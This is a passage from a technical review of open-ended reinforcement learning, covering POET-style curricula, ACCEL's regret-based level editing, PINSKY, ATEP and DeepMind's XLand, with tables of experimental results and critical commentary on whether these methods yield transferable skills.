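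The question about one policy needs more care, because a large enough network can in principle store a separate policy for every level, provided that it can tell from its observations which level it is on. Twenty of POET's walkers have about 56,000 weights in total, which is tiny for a modern network. So a single policy that succeeds on every level is good evidence of shared skill only if it is not much larger than a specialist, or if it also copes with levels it never trained on. Failure is also ambiguous. Yu and colleagues found that the algorithms of the time learned each Meta-World task separately with reasonable success but struggled with only ten at once. The tasks may have had too little in common, or the algorithms may have been poor at sharing a network between tasks. If two levels look the same but require opposite actions, no single policy can do well on both, and Jiang and colleagues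 exclude this case by requiring consistency between levels.

Wang and colleagues never trained one policy on all of a run's courses, although other researchers later did this with courses of the same kind. Their matrix of specialists doesn't show whether one policy could learn all the courses, because POET rewarded each walker only for crossing its own.

The question closest to the critics' concern is whether skills carry over to new tasks. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), a thesis in favour of open-ended training, predicts that agents trained on a wide range of challenges will be better at tasks they have never seen. Yu and colleagues, and Jiang and colleagues, predict that training on variations of one task won't have this effect. To test these predictions, researchers can train one agent on the levels and then on a new task, train another on the new task alone, and compare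 them. The continual-learning review describes a 2021 benchmark whose designers made this comparison for every pair of tasks, using a reference agent. The results depend on that agent as well as on the tasks, so the same two tasks might appear more or less alike with a different learner.

Gan and colleagues ran a comparison of this type in their sandbox. Agents explored without rewards for up to two million steps, then trained for one million steps on each of four tasks. The score runs from 0 to 1 and combines success with speed.

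| Task | Trained only on the task | Best method with free exploration first | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit a sphere | 0.509 | 0.532 | 0.584 |
| Choose the more valuable sphere | 0.351 | 0.386 | 0.588 |
| Hit a sphere and avoid a danger zone | 0.185 | 0.191 | 0.453 |
| Use a ramp to escape, then hit a sphere | 0.113 | 0.125 | 0.363 |

Free exploration closed about a third of the gap to human performance on the simplest task, but only 2% of the gap on avoiding the danger zone and 5% on using the ramp. Several of the other exploration methods did no better than training on the task alone. So removing the task from the training levels didn't produce skills that carried over well.

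The comparison also shows how hard it is to choose tasks "of another kind". All four tasks consist of rolling into a sphere on the same table, so a critic could call them one task. The test is more convincing when the new tasks differ from the training levels in their goal or rules, and when researchers fix the list before training begins. Wang and colleagues report no such test for POET, and they tested trained walkers only on other courses.

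## ACCEL: one policy trained on POET's obstacle courses

*Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* introduced ACCEL (Adversarially Compounding Complexity by Editing Levels), which trains one walker on obstacle courses like POET's. Wang and colleagues never trained a single walker on all of POET's courses. ACCEL changes courses a little at a time, as POET does, but replaces POET's hand-set score limits for new courses with regret, a more general measure from research that treats the choice of training levels as a game.

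### A teacher that picks levels

In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) named the problem unsupervised environment design. A developer supplies a simulator with some settings left open, such as the positions of walls in a maze, and an algorithm chooses those settings to suit what the agent can currently do. In game theory terms, a teacher picks levels and a student learns to score well on them. The designer chooses the teacher's goal.

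The simplest teacher, called domain randomisation, draws every setting at random. Randomly placed walls seldom form anything like a maze, and the levels don't get harder as the student improves. A minimax teacher looks for the level where the student's return is lowest. The easiest way to lower the return is to build a level that nobody can finish, and in mazes such teachers put the goal out of reach.

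Dennis and colleagues proposed a teacher that maximises regret instead. Write U(π, θ) for the average return of policy π on level θ, and π* for the best possible policy on that level. Then

REGRET(π, θ) = U(π*, θ) − U(π, θ)

An invented example with three courses shows the difference between the teachers:

| Course | Best possible return | Student's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ground | 340 | 330 | 10 |
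| Gaps of moderate width | 300 | 120 | 180 |
| A gap too wide for any walker | 40 | 20 | 20 |

The minimax teacher picks the impossible gap, because 20 is the lowest return. The regret teacher picks the moderate gaps, where the student has the most to learn. A student that plays perfectly against the regret teacher ends up with the minimax-regret policy, the one whose worst regret on any level is as small as possible:

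π(minimax regret) = the π that minimises [ the largest REGRET(π, θ) over all levels θ ]

Dennis and colleagues proved that the minimax-regret policy succeeds on every solvable level if some policy does, provided that every return is either a success or a failure and the gap between the two classes is wider than the spread within either. Failing on a solvable level gives a regret at least as large as the gap. A policy that succeeds on every solvable level never has a regret that large, so a policy that fails on one cannot have the smallest worst-case regret.

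POET's walker doesn't meet these conditions. It can fail with a score of −100 or just under 230, and 230 counts as a success, so there is no gap between failing and successful scores. A minimax-regret walker might well stop in front of an obstacle near the end of a course, because it would lose few points by doing so. The property also covers only levels that the open settings can describe.

### Two ways to estimate regret

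Nobody knows the best possible return on a newly built level, so these algorithms must estimate regret. PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design), Dennis and colleagues' method, trains a second agent, the antagonist, on the same levels and estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the student's average return. If the antagonist's best score on the moderate gaps were 220, the estimate would be 100, which is too low but still large enough to single out that course. The teacher is a neural network that builds levels and receives the estimate as its reward. It gets no reward for an impossible level, where both agents fail, or a trivial one, where both succeed.

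PAIRED can go wrong when the antagonist's advantage comes from something other than skill. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) found that in a car-racing game, PAIRED's teacher settled on simple tracks that happened to suit the antagonist. Jiang's doctoral thesis, *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023), covers the same experiments and reports that the resulting drivers scored 19 on average on copies of 20 Formula One tracks, while drivers trained on random tracks scored 341.

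Prioritised level replay has no teacher network. A random generator proposes levels, and the algorithm stores the most useful ones in a buffer and returns to them. To judge usefulness, it relies on the fact that many reinforcement learning methods also train a critic, a network that predicts the future return V(s) from the current state s. The critic's error at step t is

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

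where rₜ is the reward and γ is a discount slightly below 1. The error is positive when things go better than the critic predicted. *Prioritized Level Replay* (2020) scored levels by the average size of such errors, summed over later steps with decreasing weight, and ignored their sign. Jiang and colleagues wanted something closer to regret, so they kept only the positive sums:

score = (1/T) × [max(A₁, 0) + … + max(A_T, 0)], where Aₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

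T is the length of the attempt, and λ controls how quickly the weights shrink. A high score means the student sometimes does better than its critic predicts, which suggests that the student could do better regularly.

This is a rough estimate of regret. If a walker always freezes before a gap and its critic has learned to expect this, the errors are close to zero, although the true regret may be 250 points. Jiang notes that such estimates tend to be too low for this reason, but can also be positive for a perfect student whose critic is inaccurate. In practice, the score favours levels where the student's results are inconsistent. POET's limits of 50 and 300 have a similar effect, since they exclude courses that the walker always fails or finds easy.

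Jiang and colleagues also made a surprising change to the training. In the original method the student learned from the replayed levels and from the new random ones. They proved that if a share p of its training comes from regret-maximising replay, then at equilibrium (when neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone) its worst regret exceeds the minimum by at most

2 × (highest return − lowest return) × (1 − p)

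With returns from −100 to 300 and p = 0.5, this excess is 400, the largest possible regret, so the bound guarantees nothing. If the student plays random levels only so that the algorithm can score them, and doesn't learn from them, p is effectively 1 and the excess disappears. The proof doesn't show that training reaches the equilibrium. On the Formula One tracks, the version that doesn't learn from random levels scored 534 on average, against 408 for the original, with half as many training updates.

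### How ACCEL edits levels

Prioritised replay can only choose among levels that the random generator happens to produce. When a level has many settings, few random combinations are at the right difficulty. ACCEL keeps the buffer and the scoring, and adds mutation. In the walker experiments it works as follows:

1. A generator that produces only easy courses begins to fill a buffer with room for 1,000 courses.
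2. In one round out of ten, ACCEL draws another easy course. The student attempts it without learning, and the course enters the buffer if its score is high enough.
3. In the other nine rounds, ACCEL picks a course from the buffer. The student attempts it and learns from the attempt by proximal policy optimisation (PPO).
4. ACCEL copies that course and makes three edits to the copy. Each edit raises or lowers one setting by the same step that POET uses.
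5. The student attempts the edited copy without learning. ACCEL scores both versions, and high-scoring courses push low-scoring ones out of the buffer.

The choice in step 3 follows the rule from prioritised level replay, which *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) still uses. Part of a course's probability depends on its rank by score, and the rest on how long ago the student last played it. The walker experiments weight the two parts equally. The rank part is proportional to (1/rank)¹⁰, which makes it 1,024 times as large for the top course as for the second. About half of all replays therefore go to the course with the highest score at the time. Replaying a course changes its score, so the top course varies over training.

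ACCEL relies on regret changing smoothly with a course's settings. If it does, a small edit to a useful course will often produce another useful course, and a long series of edits can lead to courses that random sampling would almost never find. ACCEL has no transfers and no novelty bonus, and because it trains only one student, nobody has to choose which agent to use on an unfamiliar course.

Regret also works where POET's score limits don't. In *Watts*, Dharna, Summers and colleagues (2022) ran POET on mazes that reward the agent only for reaching the goal, and accepted new mazes if the agent scored between 0.1 and 0.9. Only about one proposed maze in 800 passed, because an agent that hasn't reached the goal scores zero however close it came. They also object to Dennis and colleagues' description of POET as a population of minimax teachers, and they have a point, since POET's lower limit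 rejects the impossible levels that a minimax teacher would build.

### Results in mazes

The ACCEL team first trained agents in mazes on a 15 × 15 grid, where each agent saw only a small area around itself. ACCEL started from empty rooms and edited them by adding or removing blocks and moving the goal. After 20,000 updates, the researchers tested each agent on 12 kinds of maze without further training (zero-shot). The table gives the average share of attempts that reached the goal across five training runs per method.

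| Method | Share solved |
|---|---|
| Minimax teacher | 0.05 |
| PAIRED | 0.39 |
| Domain randomisation | 0.62 |
| Prioritised level replay | 0.71 |
| ACCEL | 0.90 |

The minimax and PAIRED agents came from an earlier study and had trained for about 30,000 updates, so a lack of training doesn't explain their low scores.

Editing accounts for much of ACCEL's lead. In a shorter comparison, the team replaced the edited levels with the same number of extra random ones, and the share solved fell from 0.79 to 0.58. The edits also produce levels that earlier versions of the student can't handle. In one line of descent, all four saved versions of the student could solve the maze at generation 27, but only the two latest did well at generation 63.

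ACCEL's agents also did best on much larger mazes. On a 51 × 51 grid they solved 53% of mazes, against 25% for prioritised replay, and on a 101 × 101 grid they solved 8%, against 4%. The successful agents had learned roughly the rule of keeping one hand on the wall, which works in any maze whose walls are all connected. This supports the objection that such benchmarks contain one task, because an agent that follows this one rule can solve a very large number of mazes with very different layouts.

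### Results on POET's terrain

The walker experiments began with all eight of POET's settings, including stairs. After 30,000 updates, ACCEL's walkers averaged a return of 203 across six kinds of test course, against 103 for prioritised replay and 61 for domain randomisation. ACCEL's average fell to 141 when the generator drew from the full range of difficulty instead of starting with easy courses.

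For a closer comparison with POET, the team used the five settings from Wang and colleagues' main experiments, leaving out stairs. They trained each method ten times from different random starts, for 50,000 updates each. During training, ACCEL's buffer held a growing number of courses that met all three of POET's thresholds for an extremely challenging course. POET produced none without transfers. The comparison slightly favors ACCEL, because Wang and colleagues counted only courses that a walker had solved, whereas ACCEL keeps courses for their estimated regret, whether or not the student can cross them.

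Solved rates on test courses measure what the student could do. The team compared ACCEL with prioritised replay and ALP-GMM, which adjusts the mix of training courses according to the learner's recent progress. ALP-GMM is a type of curriculum that Wang and colleagues hadn't tested.

| Test courses | Prioritised replay | ALP-GMM | ACCEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stumps of height 2 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.44 |
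| Gaps of width 5 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Roughness of 5 | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.73 |
| Stairs, never seen in training | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| Hard version of Gym's walker | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| Extremely challenging courses | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.12 |

For the last row, each of the 1,000 attempts used newly drawn settings that met all three thresholds. ACCEL's walkers crossed about one in eight of these courses. They did best on every test, although the difference from ALP-GMM on gaps is within the margin of error.

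ACCEL's lead over other methods may not carry over to other domains. In Kinetix, a later benchmark of random physics scenes, methods of this family failed to beat training on random levels. On the walker, Teoh and colleagues found that ACCEL kept returning to a limited set of simpler courses where its regret estimate stayed high. When they added their measure of unfamiliar states and actions to the score, the walkers did better on five of six kinds of test course and equally well on the sixth.

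### What the comparison with POET leaves out

The team also tested ACCEL's walkers on the settings of six extremely challenging courses that POET had solved. Each of the ten walkers made 100 attempts per setting. The average success rate was between 0 and 3% on five of the settings and 12% on the sixth. Nine of the ten walkers succeeded at least once across the six settings.

The ACCEL researchers caution that the comparison isn't perfect. POET fixes the random seed of each course, while ACCEL's walkers faced a new arrangement of obstacles on every attempt. Jiang adds that POET's walkers always act the same way in the same situation, so a walker that has crossed its course once will always cross it. The ACCEL team didn't test POET's walkers on new seeds, and left a full comparison with population-based methods to future work because of the computation required.

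The computation is easier to compare, though the paper gives two figures. Its introduction says ACCEL used less than 0.05% of POET's simulated steps, while a later passage says less than 0.5%. The larger figure fits the step counts. A POET run of 25,200 iterations takes about 516 billion steps, assuming a full population and attempts of maximum length. ACCEL used 2.07 billion steps for 30,000 updates, or 0.4% of that. At the same rate, the runs of 50,000 updates used about 3.5 billion steps, or 0.7%. Each of these runs used a single graphics processor.

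Part of this saving may come from ACCEL's use of PPO in place of evolution strategies, rather than from the way it chooses courses. When Dharna and colleagues rebuilt POET in their own software, 10,000 iterations took about three and a half days with evolution strategies and 28 hours with PPO. POET's computation also produced a collection of specialists, whereas ACCEL trained one policy.

### Does one policy mean one task?

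ACCEL's results weaken the claim that POET's courses need separate specialists. The student's policy has two hidden layers of 64 units and about 6,000 weights, roughly twice as many as one POET walker and a ninth as many as POET's 20 walkers together. It has little room to store a separate gait for every course, and it handled many courses it hadn't trained on. Training on varied courses also lowered its performance only slightly. An identical network trained for a billion steps on only the hard version of Gym's walker scored 239 on that version, and the ACCEL walkers trained on all eight settings scored 236.

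The evidence is weaker on the most extreme courses, where POET's walkers cross their own courses every time and ACCEL's cross about one in eight. These courses may need precise adjustments that conflict with one another, which would give a specialist an advantage. But the network trained only on Gym's hard courses didn't reach the 300 points that count as solving them either, so the limit may come from the training method or the size of the network.

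A single network can learn several tasks, especially when a rangefinder shows it which obstacle comes next, so even a policy that crossed every course wouldn't prove that the courses pose one task. The solved rates suggest that different obstacles require partly separate abilities. ALP-GMM's walkers were almost as good as ACCEL's on gaps, but crossed only 7% of the stump courses, against 44% for ACCEL's. They also beat the prioritised-replay walkers on gaps but did worse on rough ground, though the second difference is only about two standard errors. By De Jong and Pollack's argument, such a reversal requires at least two abilities. The walker therefore seems to learn several movements, whereas the maze agents learned one rule, though all the movements serve the same goal of getting to the right.

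The stairs test is the closest to a measure of whether skills carry over to something new. ACCEL's walkers, which had learned to handle stumps, gaps and rough ground, crossed 12% of the staircases, against 1 or 2% for the other methods. That is some carry-over, but not much. Stairs may simply be hard, since even walkers that had trained on them scored lower there than on any other test.

Jiang suggests combining the two approaches by distilling a population of specialists into one network, training it to imitate them all. Doing this with POET's walkers and testing the network on new courses with the same settings would show how much of their skill a single policy can learn. It could also show whether POET's many lineages lead to movements that ACCEL's single student never finds.

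## POET with other games, bodies and controllers

ACCEL replaced POET's population with a single student. Other researchers kept POET's loop and mainly changed one part, either the game, the terrain, the robot's body or the network that controls it. Their experiments show how much of POET's behaviour depended on its simple walker. They also help explain why POET's runs slow down. A run can stall because the encoding can't produce any more new courses, or because the agents can't learn the courses it does produce.

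### Dungeons instead of hills

*Co-generation of game levels and game-playing agents* introduced PINSKY, which applies POET to two simple video games. In dZelda, the player takes a key to a door while monsters give chase. In Solarfox, the player collects coins while two enemies shoot from the edge of the map. Each level is a map of tiles. PINSKY makes a new level by copying an old one and adding, removing or moving an object, and after each change there is a 50% chance of another. The agent is a neural network that receives the whole map and the direction the player is facing.

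Games give points only for a few events, so POET's score limits would not sort levels well. PINSKY uses two test players instead. It rejects a level as too easy if a player that moves at random can win it, and as too hard if a tree-search program, which plans by simulating the game ahead, can't win with 40 milliseconds of planning per move. Every level that PINSKY keeps is therefore known to be winnable, whereas an unsolved course in POET may be impossible.

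| Game | Reward | Playable levels | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solarfox | Game's own points | 448 | 85% |
| dZelda, one door | Game's own points | 684 | 65% |
| dZelda, one door (two runs) | For winning quickly | 1,512 and 1,251 | 90% and 83% |
| dZelda, several doors | Game's own points | 1,353 | 13% |
| dZelda, several doors | For winning quickly | 1,344 | 29% |

The reward made a large difference in dZelda. The original game gives one point each for killing a monster, picking up the key and opening the door, so an agent can outscore a winner just by killing monsters. One agent took the key, killed a monster and then just kept swinging its sword. PINSKY replaced the points with a reward of 1 − n/500 for winning after n steps, n/500 − 1 for dying after n steps, and 0 for doing neither within 500 steps.

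Even with the better reward, the agents solved fewer than a third of the levels with several doors. The tree-search program could win all of them, so the levels were possible and the failures came from the agents or their training. The comparison is a little unfair to the agents, because the search program can try out moves in a copy of the game before making them.

The PINSKY team also tested whether agents could solve the levels without PINSKY. For each run, they took an easy, a medium and a hard level from one line of descent and trained a new network on the three in order. In Solarfox, the new networks solved all three levels, but training directly on the hard level also worked. In dZelda, they solved the easy and medium levels from one run and only the easy level from each of the other four. The team concluded that transfers are critical, but the test compares PINSKY with a very short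 curriculum, so it can't separate the effect of transfers from that of everything else PINSKY does.

dZelda demands more kinds of behaviour than an obstacle course does. The agent has to do things in the right order, and has to decide whether to fight a monster or avoid it. But this variety came from the people who chose the game. Within a run, PINSKY changes only the map, and no agent plays both games. The software that runs the games would also allow an algorithm to change their rules, which the team left to future work.

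### Transfers between kinds of level

In the runs that used the game's own points, about half of the dZelda levels got a new agent in each round of transfers, assuming a full population of 30. That is close to the rate in the original POET, where luck in the extra training step was probably part of the cause. PINSKY has no such step, and Dharna and colleagues suggest that its rate is high because an agent that kills two monsters replaces one that kills one, even though it is no closer to the door. In Solarfox, where points come only from the coins the player has to collect, the rate was about 7%.

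Dharna and colleagues then asked how often agents move between different kinds of level. They described each dZelda level by six numbers: the counts of doors, monsters, inner walls and keys, the distance from the start to the nearest key, and the distance from that key to the door or doors. They put two levels in the same "species" if the cosine similarity of their lists was at least 0.85 (1 means the lists are proportional).

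This grouping is only loosely related to skill. One of the paper's example levels has the list (2, 3, 3, 6, 2, 16). If only the last distance were shortened, from 16 steps to 4, the similarity would be 0.80 and the two levels would belong to different species. Moving a monster next to the player's starting point could make a level much harder without changing its list.

Most transfers stayed within a species (66% in one run with several doors). But in the six runs that used the playability test, between 39% and 75% of the solved levels had received an agent from another species. Dharna and colleagues write that these levels "required" such transfers, but the data don't show that the levels would have gone unsolved without them.

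Level 80 is a good example of a stepping stone. It was a copy of level 75, except that a monster stood directly on the shortest route to the key. No agent solved level 80 while it was active, but the agent that trained there could win level 75, which level 75's own agent had failed to solve.

When Dharna and colleagues removed the playability test, most levels in a run fell into one species, and the share solved dropped to 61% with one door and 10% with several. Some of those levels may have been impossible, which would explain part of the drop. The loss of variety is the more interesting result, though it rests on one run of each game. No single agent in any run could win every level, and they suspect that the network's design prevents it. The network's input is a map of the whole level, and they suggest that a view centred on the player might transfer better between levels.

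### Six legs on three-dimensional ground

*Open-Ended Learning Strategies for Learning Complex Locomotion Skills* (Zhou and Vanschoren, 2022) applies Enhanced POET to a simulated robot with six legs and 18 joints. The terrain is a surface, so the network that generates it takes two coordinates and returns a height. That network supplies 70% of the terrain and a random bowl shape supplies the rest. The bowl changes at every iteration, which should reduce the overfitting that POET's fixed courses allow.

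Zhou and Vanschoren tested the trained robots on 32 new terrains from a separate run, with five attempts on each:

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 72% | 26% | 0% | 36% |
| Soft actor-critic | 78% | 40% | 0% | 43% |
| Enhanced POET | 91% | 79% | 0% | 64% |
| Enhanced POET with soft actor-critic | 91% | 82% | 3% | 66% |

Soft actor-critic is a learning method that also rewards an agent for keeping its actions varied. For the last row, Zhou and Vanschoren trained a soft actor-critic agent alongside the POET population and regularly added it to the pool, which gave a small gain.

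Enhanced POET's lead over the first two methods is large, but those methods trained only on random bowls, which are easier than the terrain Enhanced POET used. The test terrains also came from Enhanced POET's own generator. The experiment therefore shows that training on varied terrain helps on more terrain of that kind, but it gives much less evidence about whether POET's way of choosing that terrain matters. Nobody checked that the hard terrains were passable, so the row of zeros could be due to either poor performance by the robot or impassable terrain.

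The new body makes walking harder to learn, but the kind of challenge is the same. The robot is still rewarded for moving forward, and Zhou and Vanschoren note that their terrain lacks small deep gaps, stairs and obstacles. Researchers disagree about how to describe such set-ups. *Parental Guidance* (2025), which presents a preliminary system where agents and terrain also evolve together, describes sparse reward and diverse terrain as inducing a "multi-task setting", whereas a critic of POET would call it one task.

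### Evolving the legs as well

Wang and colleagues had suggested evolving the walker's body along with its courses. Stensby, Ellefsen and Glette (2021) did this with the original two-legged walker in *Co-optimising Robot Morphology and Controller in a Simulated Open-Ended Environment*. Eight numbers set the width and length of its four leg segments, each within 75% of the original size. Every course has a population of 192 walkers, each with its own legs and network, and a transfer copies a whole population to another course.

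Evolving a body and its controller together often gets stuck early. The controller adapts to one pair of legs, so any change to the legs makes the walker worse at first, and evolution discards the change. Stensby and colleagues tested whether varying the courses would preserve more body shapes. They ran POET and two alternatives ten times each. One alternative kept the walkers on flat ground. The other was a hand-made curriculum of five courses, one flat and four with a single type of obstacle each. The walkers moved to the next course every five generations, and each obstacle course became harder once a walker scored 150 on it.

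POET kept the widest range of leg shapes, even within the single population on its flat course. Stensby and colleagues suspect that transfers favour varied populations, which are more likely to contain a body that suits a new course, but say that this needs further experiments. The evaluation budget may also have contributed. Every method got 384,000 evaluations, enough for 2,000 generations of one population, but POET split them among several courses, so its flat-course population had fewer generations in which to converge on one shape.

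Walkers trained on the hand-made curriculum did better than POET's on the hardest unseen courses, though POET's did better on slightly altered versions of their own courses. The curriculum's walkers scored lower on flat ground, probably because a careful gait that works on all five courses is slow. As with ACCEL, practice on many courses produced a more general walker than POET's separate populations did. Stensby and colleagues note that their POET runs were too short to reach very difficult courses.

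Leg sizes are continuous settings, so the body varies parametrically. The walker always has two legs with two segments each, and the study counts different shapes, not different ways of moving. According to the survey *Embodied Co-Design for Rapidly Evolving Agents* (2025), later systems go further. In one, called MECE, trained policies decide how both the body and the environment change. In another, a language model generates the environments.

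### Skills without a reward

One descendant of POET changes its single goal, the feature critics object to most. Nasir and colleagues describe work by Quessy and Richardson that combines POET with unsupervised skill discovery, in which an agent learns behaviours without a task reward. A common method gives the agent a random label at the start of each attempt and rewards it for behaving in a way that lets a second network guess the label. With ten labels, a walker has to learn ten distinguishable behaviours on the same ground, instead of the single one POET rewards.

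This could widen the range of skills, but a walker could pass the label test with trivial differences, such as stopping at ten different places. Whether distinguishable behaviours are useful depends on whether they help on later courses, and the same question applies to POET's own courses.

### Controllers that grow

Nasir and colleagues themselves changed the walker's network, because they argue that one of fixed size must eventually meet courses too complex for it. Their system, ATEP (Augmentative Topology Enhanced POET), evolves the walkers with NEAT, as Enhanced POET does its terrain, so the walkers' networks also start small and grow. Each course has a population of networks, which NEAT divides into species by the distance

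δ = c₁E/N + c₂D/N + c₃W

N is the number of genes (nodes and connections) in the larger network. E and D both count genes that only one of the two networks has. E counts those newer than any gene in the other network, and D counts the rest. W is the average difference in weight between the connections that both networks have, and the three constants set how much each term contributes.

They tried two rules for transfers:

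- **Fitness-based.** The best network from another course takes Enhanced POET's two tests on the new course. If it passes both, its whole population replaces the resident one.
- **Species-based.** If the best networks of two courses lie within a threshold distance δ of each other, the visitor's species replaces the matching resident species. The other resident species stay. The rule doesn't compare scores on the new course at all.

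The experiments compared both versions with Enhanced POET, run once with its usual network and once with a smaller one that had two layers of 20 nodes. They also tested ATEP with random transfers and with no transfers. All runs had 20 active courses.

Nasir and colleagues judged the runs mainly by ANNECS, the count of new courses that a run creates and later solves. With the small network, Enhanced POET's count stayed far below the others and never reached 80. With the usual network, it kept pace with ATEP at first and then slowed. Fitness-based ATEP finished higher than Enhanced POET but also slowed a little, which they attribute to the loss of useful skills when a whole population is replaced. Species-based ATEP rose steadily and pulled ahead in the second half. The versions with random transfers or none did so badly that the team stopped them early.

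### Too few courses or too small a network?

Enhanced POET got past the original POET's plateau with the same walker network on richer terrain, so that plateau was mostly due to the original terrain encoding. In PINSKY, the evidence suggests the agents were the limit, because the system kept generating winnable levels but the agents failed to solve most of those with several doors. Dharna and colleagues found another cause when they rebuilt POET in their Watts software. A walker quickly scored above the filter's upper limit on flat ground but below its lower limit on harder courses, so POET stopped adding difficult ones. Training walkers with some randomness in their actions fixed this.

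Nasir and colleagues attribute Enhanced POET's later slowdown to the size of the network. Their two fixed networks support this, since both use the same algorithm but the smaller has only about 1,000 weights, compared with 2,800 for the larger. They predict that an even larger fixed network would only delay the slowdown, but did not test one.

ATEP itself is weaker support. For most of the run, the species-based version had fewer nodes than the other methods, so it didn't succeed by having a larger network. The fitness-based version added nodes quickly, but its progress still slowed. ATEP also uses a different learning algorithm from Enhanced POET, keeps a whole population for each course and uses far more evaluations, although its networks needed so little compute that a run took only about three times as long. A version of NEAT that could change weights but not add nodes would have shown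 whether growth matters.

Network capacity alone doesn't explain the timing either. With networks of the same size, Enhanced POET slowed much later in Wang and colleagues' runs, which had 40 active courses, than in Nasir and colleagues' runs, which had 20. The number of active courses, or chance, must matter too.

Chance is hard to rule out because each method had only two random seeds. If two methods were equally good, both runs of the first would still beat both runs of the second one time in six. Adding seeds would take a lot of compute, since a single run took 50,000 to 200,000 CPU hours, or 10 to 30 days on a cluster of 264 cores.

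Nasir and colleagues also tested the walkers on unfamiliar ground. They took the 20 latest courses from each of four methods, along with the latest agents that could solve them, and ran each method's agents on the 60 courses from the other three. Species-based ATEP did best, leaving only 10% unsolved. But the methods were tested on different sets of courses, and the small fixed network's agents had to attempt the courses made by species-based ATEP, while species-based ATEP's own agents did not. The 10% is also a result for 20 agents together, so it doesn't show that any one of them could cross 90% of the courses.

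ATEP's walkers have the same body and goal as POET's and, judging by their ANNECS count, cross more courses. A larger or better-shaped network might learn a movement that a fixed one can't, but ANNECS would not show this. The closest evidence is that walkers in the species-based version of ATEP chose more varied actions than those in the fitness-based version.

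## XLand and AdA: varying the goal as well as the world

A walker on POET's courses only has to reach the far end. XLand, a three-dimensional simulator from DeepMind, varies the agent's goal as well as the terrain. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) trained each policy on a vast range of goals in XLand. AdA, a successor agent, also had to discover hidden rules by experiment.

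### Building a level from a world, goals and other players

XLand's software builds the world from tiles at six heights, joined by ramps and enclosed by walls. It scatters cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in black, purple or yellow. Up to three players see the world in first person and can walk, look around and carry an object. Each also has a gadget that either freezes an object in place for five seconds or removes an object or a player for three seconds and returns it to its starting point. An attempt lasts 900 steps, or two minutes.

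Every player has a goal, and trained policies or simple scripts control the agent's co-players. Stooke and colleagues call each combination of world, goals and co-players a task. "Level" is a safer term, because many of these combinations differ only in a colour or a wall.

Goals are built from predicates, which are statements about the simulation that are true (1) or false (0). The four relations are near (within a metre), on, see and hold. Applying them to the players, the objects and five colours of floor gives 212 predicates. An option joins up to three predicates or their negations with "and", and a goal joins up to three options with "or".

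One of the paper's goals has two options. The player must hold a purple sphere while near a yellow sphere, or be near a yellow sphere while seeing an opponent who isn't holding it. Write

a = hold(me, purple sphere)

b = near(me, yellow sphere)

c = see(me, opponent)

d = not hold(opponent, yellow sphere)

The reward at each step is then

r = min(ab + bcd, 1)

| Situation | a | b | c | d | Reward |
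|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying the purple sphere, far from the yellow one, alone | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Carrying the purple sphere beside the yellow one, alone | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The same, with an empty-handed opponent in view | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Purple sphere dropped, opponent in view holding the yellow one | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A player that takes 40 seconds to get the purple sphere to the yellow one, and then stays there, earns 600 of the possible 900 points. The policy receives its own goal as an input, but not the other players' goals or its own reward, so it has to infer from the picture whether it has succeeded.

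Pairing one player's goal with another's defines a game. In hide and seek, one player's goal is see(me, opponent) and the other's is not see(opponent, me). Capture the flag and a version of rock-paper-scissors with coloured spheres need a few more predicates.

### Filtering the training levels

Most random combinations are too hard or too easy to teach anything. Before the agent trains on a new level, it makes ten attempts there, and so does a control player that acts at random. The level enters training only if

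1. the agent rarely scores above a high mark,
2. the agent usually beats the random player by some margin, and
3. the random player's average score is low.

Stooke and colleagues illustrate the tests with a high mark of 450, a margin of 2 that the agent must exceed in all ten attempts, and a limit of 5 for the random player. With these settings, a level where the agent scores between 20 and 300 and the random player averages 1 would pass. A single score of 500 would rule the level out as too easy, and a single zero as too hard.

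XLand's thresholds change during training, whereas POET's score limits stay fixed. XLand trains several agents in parallel, each with its own thresholds. When one agent clearly outperforms another, a copy of the stronger agent replaces the weaker one, with slightly altered thresholds.

The terrain comes partly from a simpler method related to POET. Stooke and colleagues trained one agent with one goal, to get near a yellow object, starting in an open room. Their software repeatedly altered a layout and kept the result if the agent succeeded in at least one but fewer than 50 of 100 attempts. The layouts became more intricate as the agent improved, and the team saved them along the way for use with other goals.

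Training ran for five generations. Each new generation spent its first four billion steps partly imitating the previous generation's best agent, and the best agents from earlier generations joined the pool of co-players. The first two generations used a different reward, which the agent earned alternately for making its goal true and making it false again. This gives the agent a reason to keep moving things around, whereas under the ordinary reward doing so risks undoing a success it can't see.

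### Comparing scores across different goals

An agent that only has to hold a sphere that is in plain view can score nearly 900, while 450 may be a good score for an agent competing for the sphere with an equally skilled rival. Averaging raw scores would give the easy goals too much weight, so Stooke and colleagues divide an agent's score on each goal by the best score that a mixture of their trained agents can guarantee on it. They then sort these normalised scores from worst to best and take the score at every percentile from 0 to 50.

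One agent counts as better than another only if it scores at least as high at every percentile and higher at one or more. Suppose agent A scores 0.2 at the 10th percentile and 0.9 at the median, while agent B scores 0 and 1.0. Neither is better, because B has the higher median but fails completely on at least a tenth of all goals. Because the percentiles stop at the median, an agent that masters 40% of the goals and fails the rest scores zero at every one.

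This rewards breadth, as the team intended. But scores are measured relative to the team's own agents, so a score of 100% means matching those agents and doesn't show how a person would do.

### What the XLand agent could do

The generated test set had 1,678 world-game pairs, each played with seven sets of co-player policies, which makes 11,746 levels. None of these worlds or games appeared in training.

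| Measure on the test set | After generation 2 | After generation 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Levels with any reward at all | 91% | 95% |
| Normalised score, 10th percentile | 23% | 82% |
| Normalised score, median | 79% | 112% |

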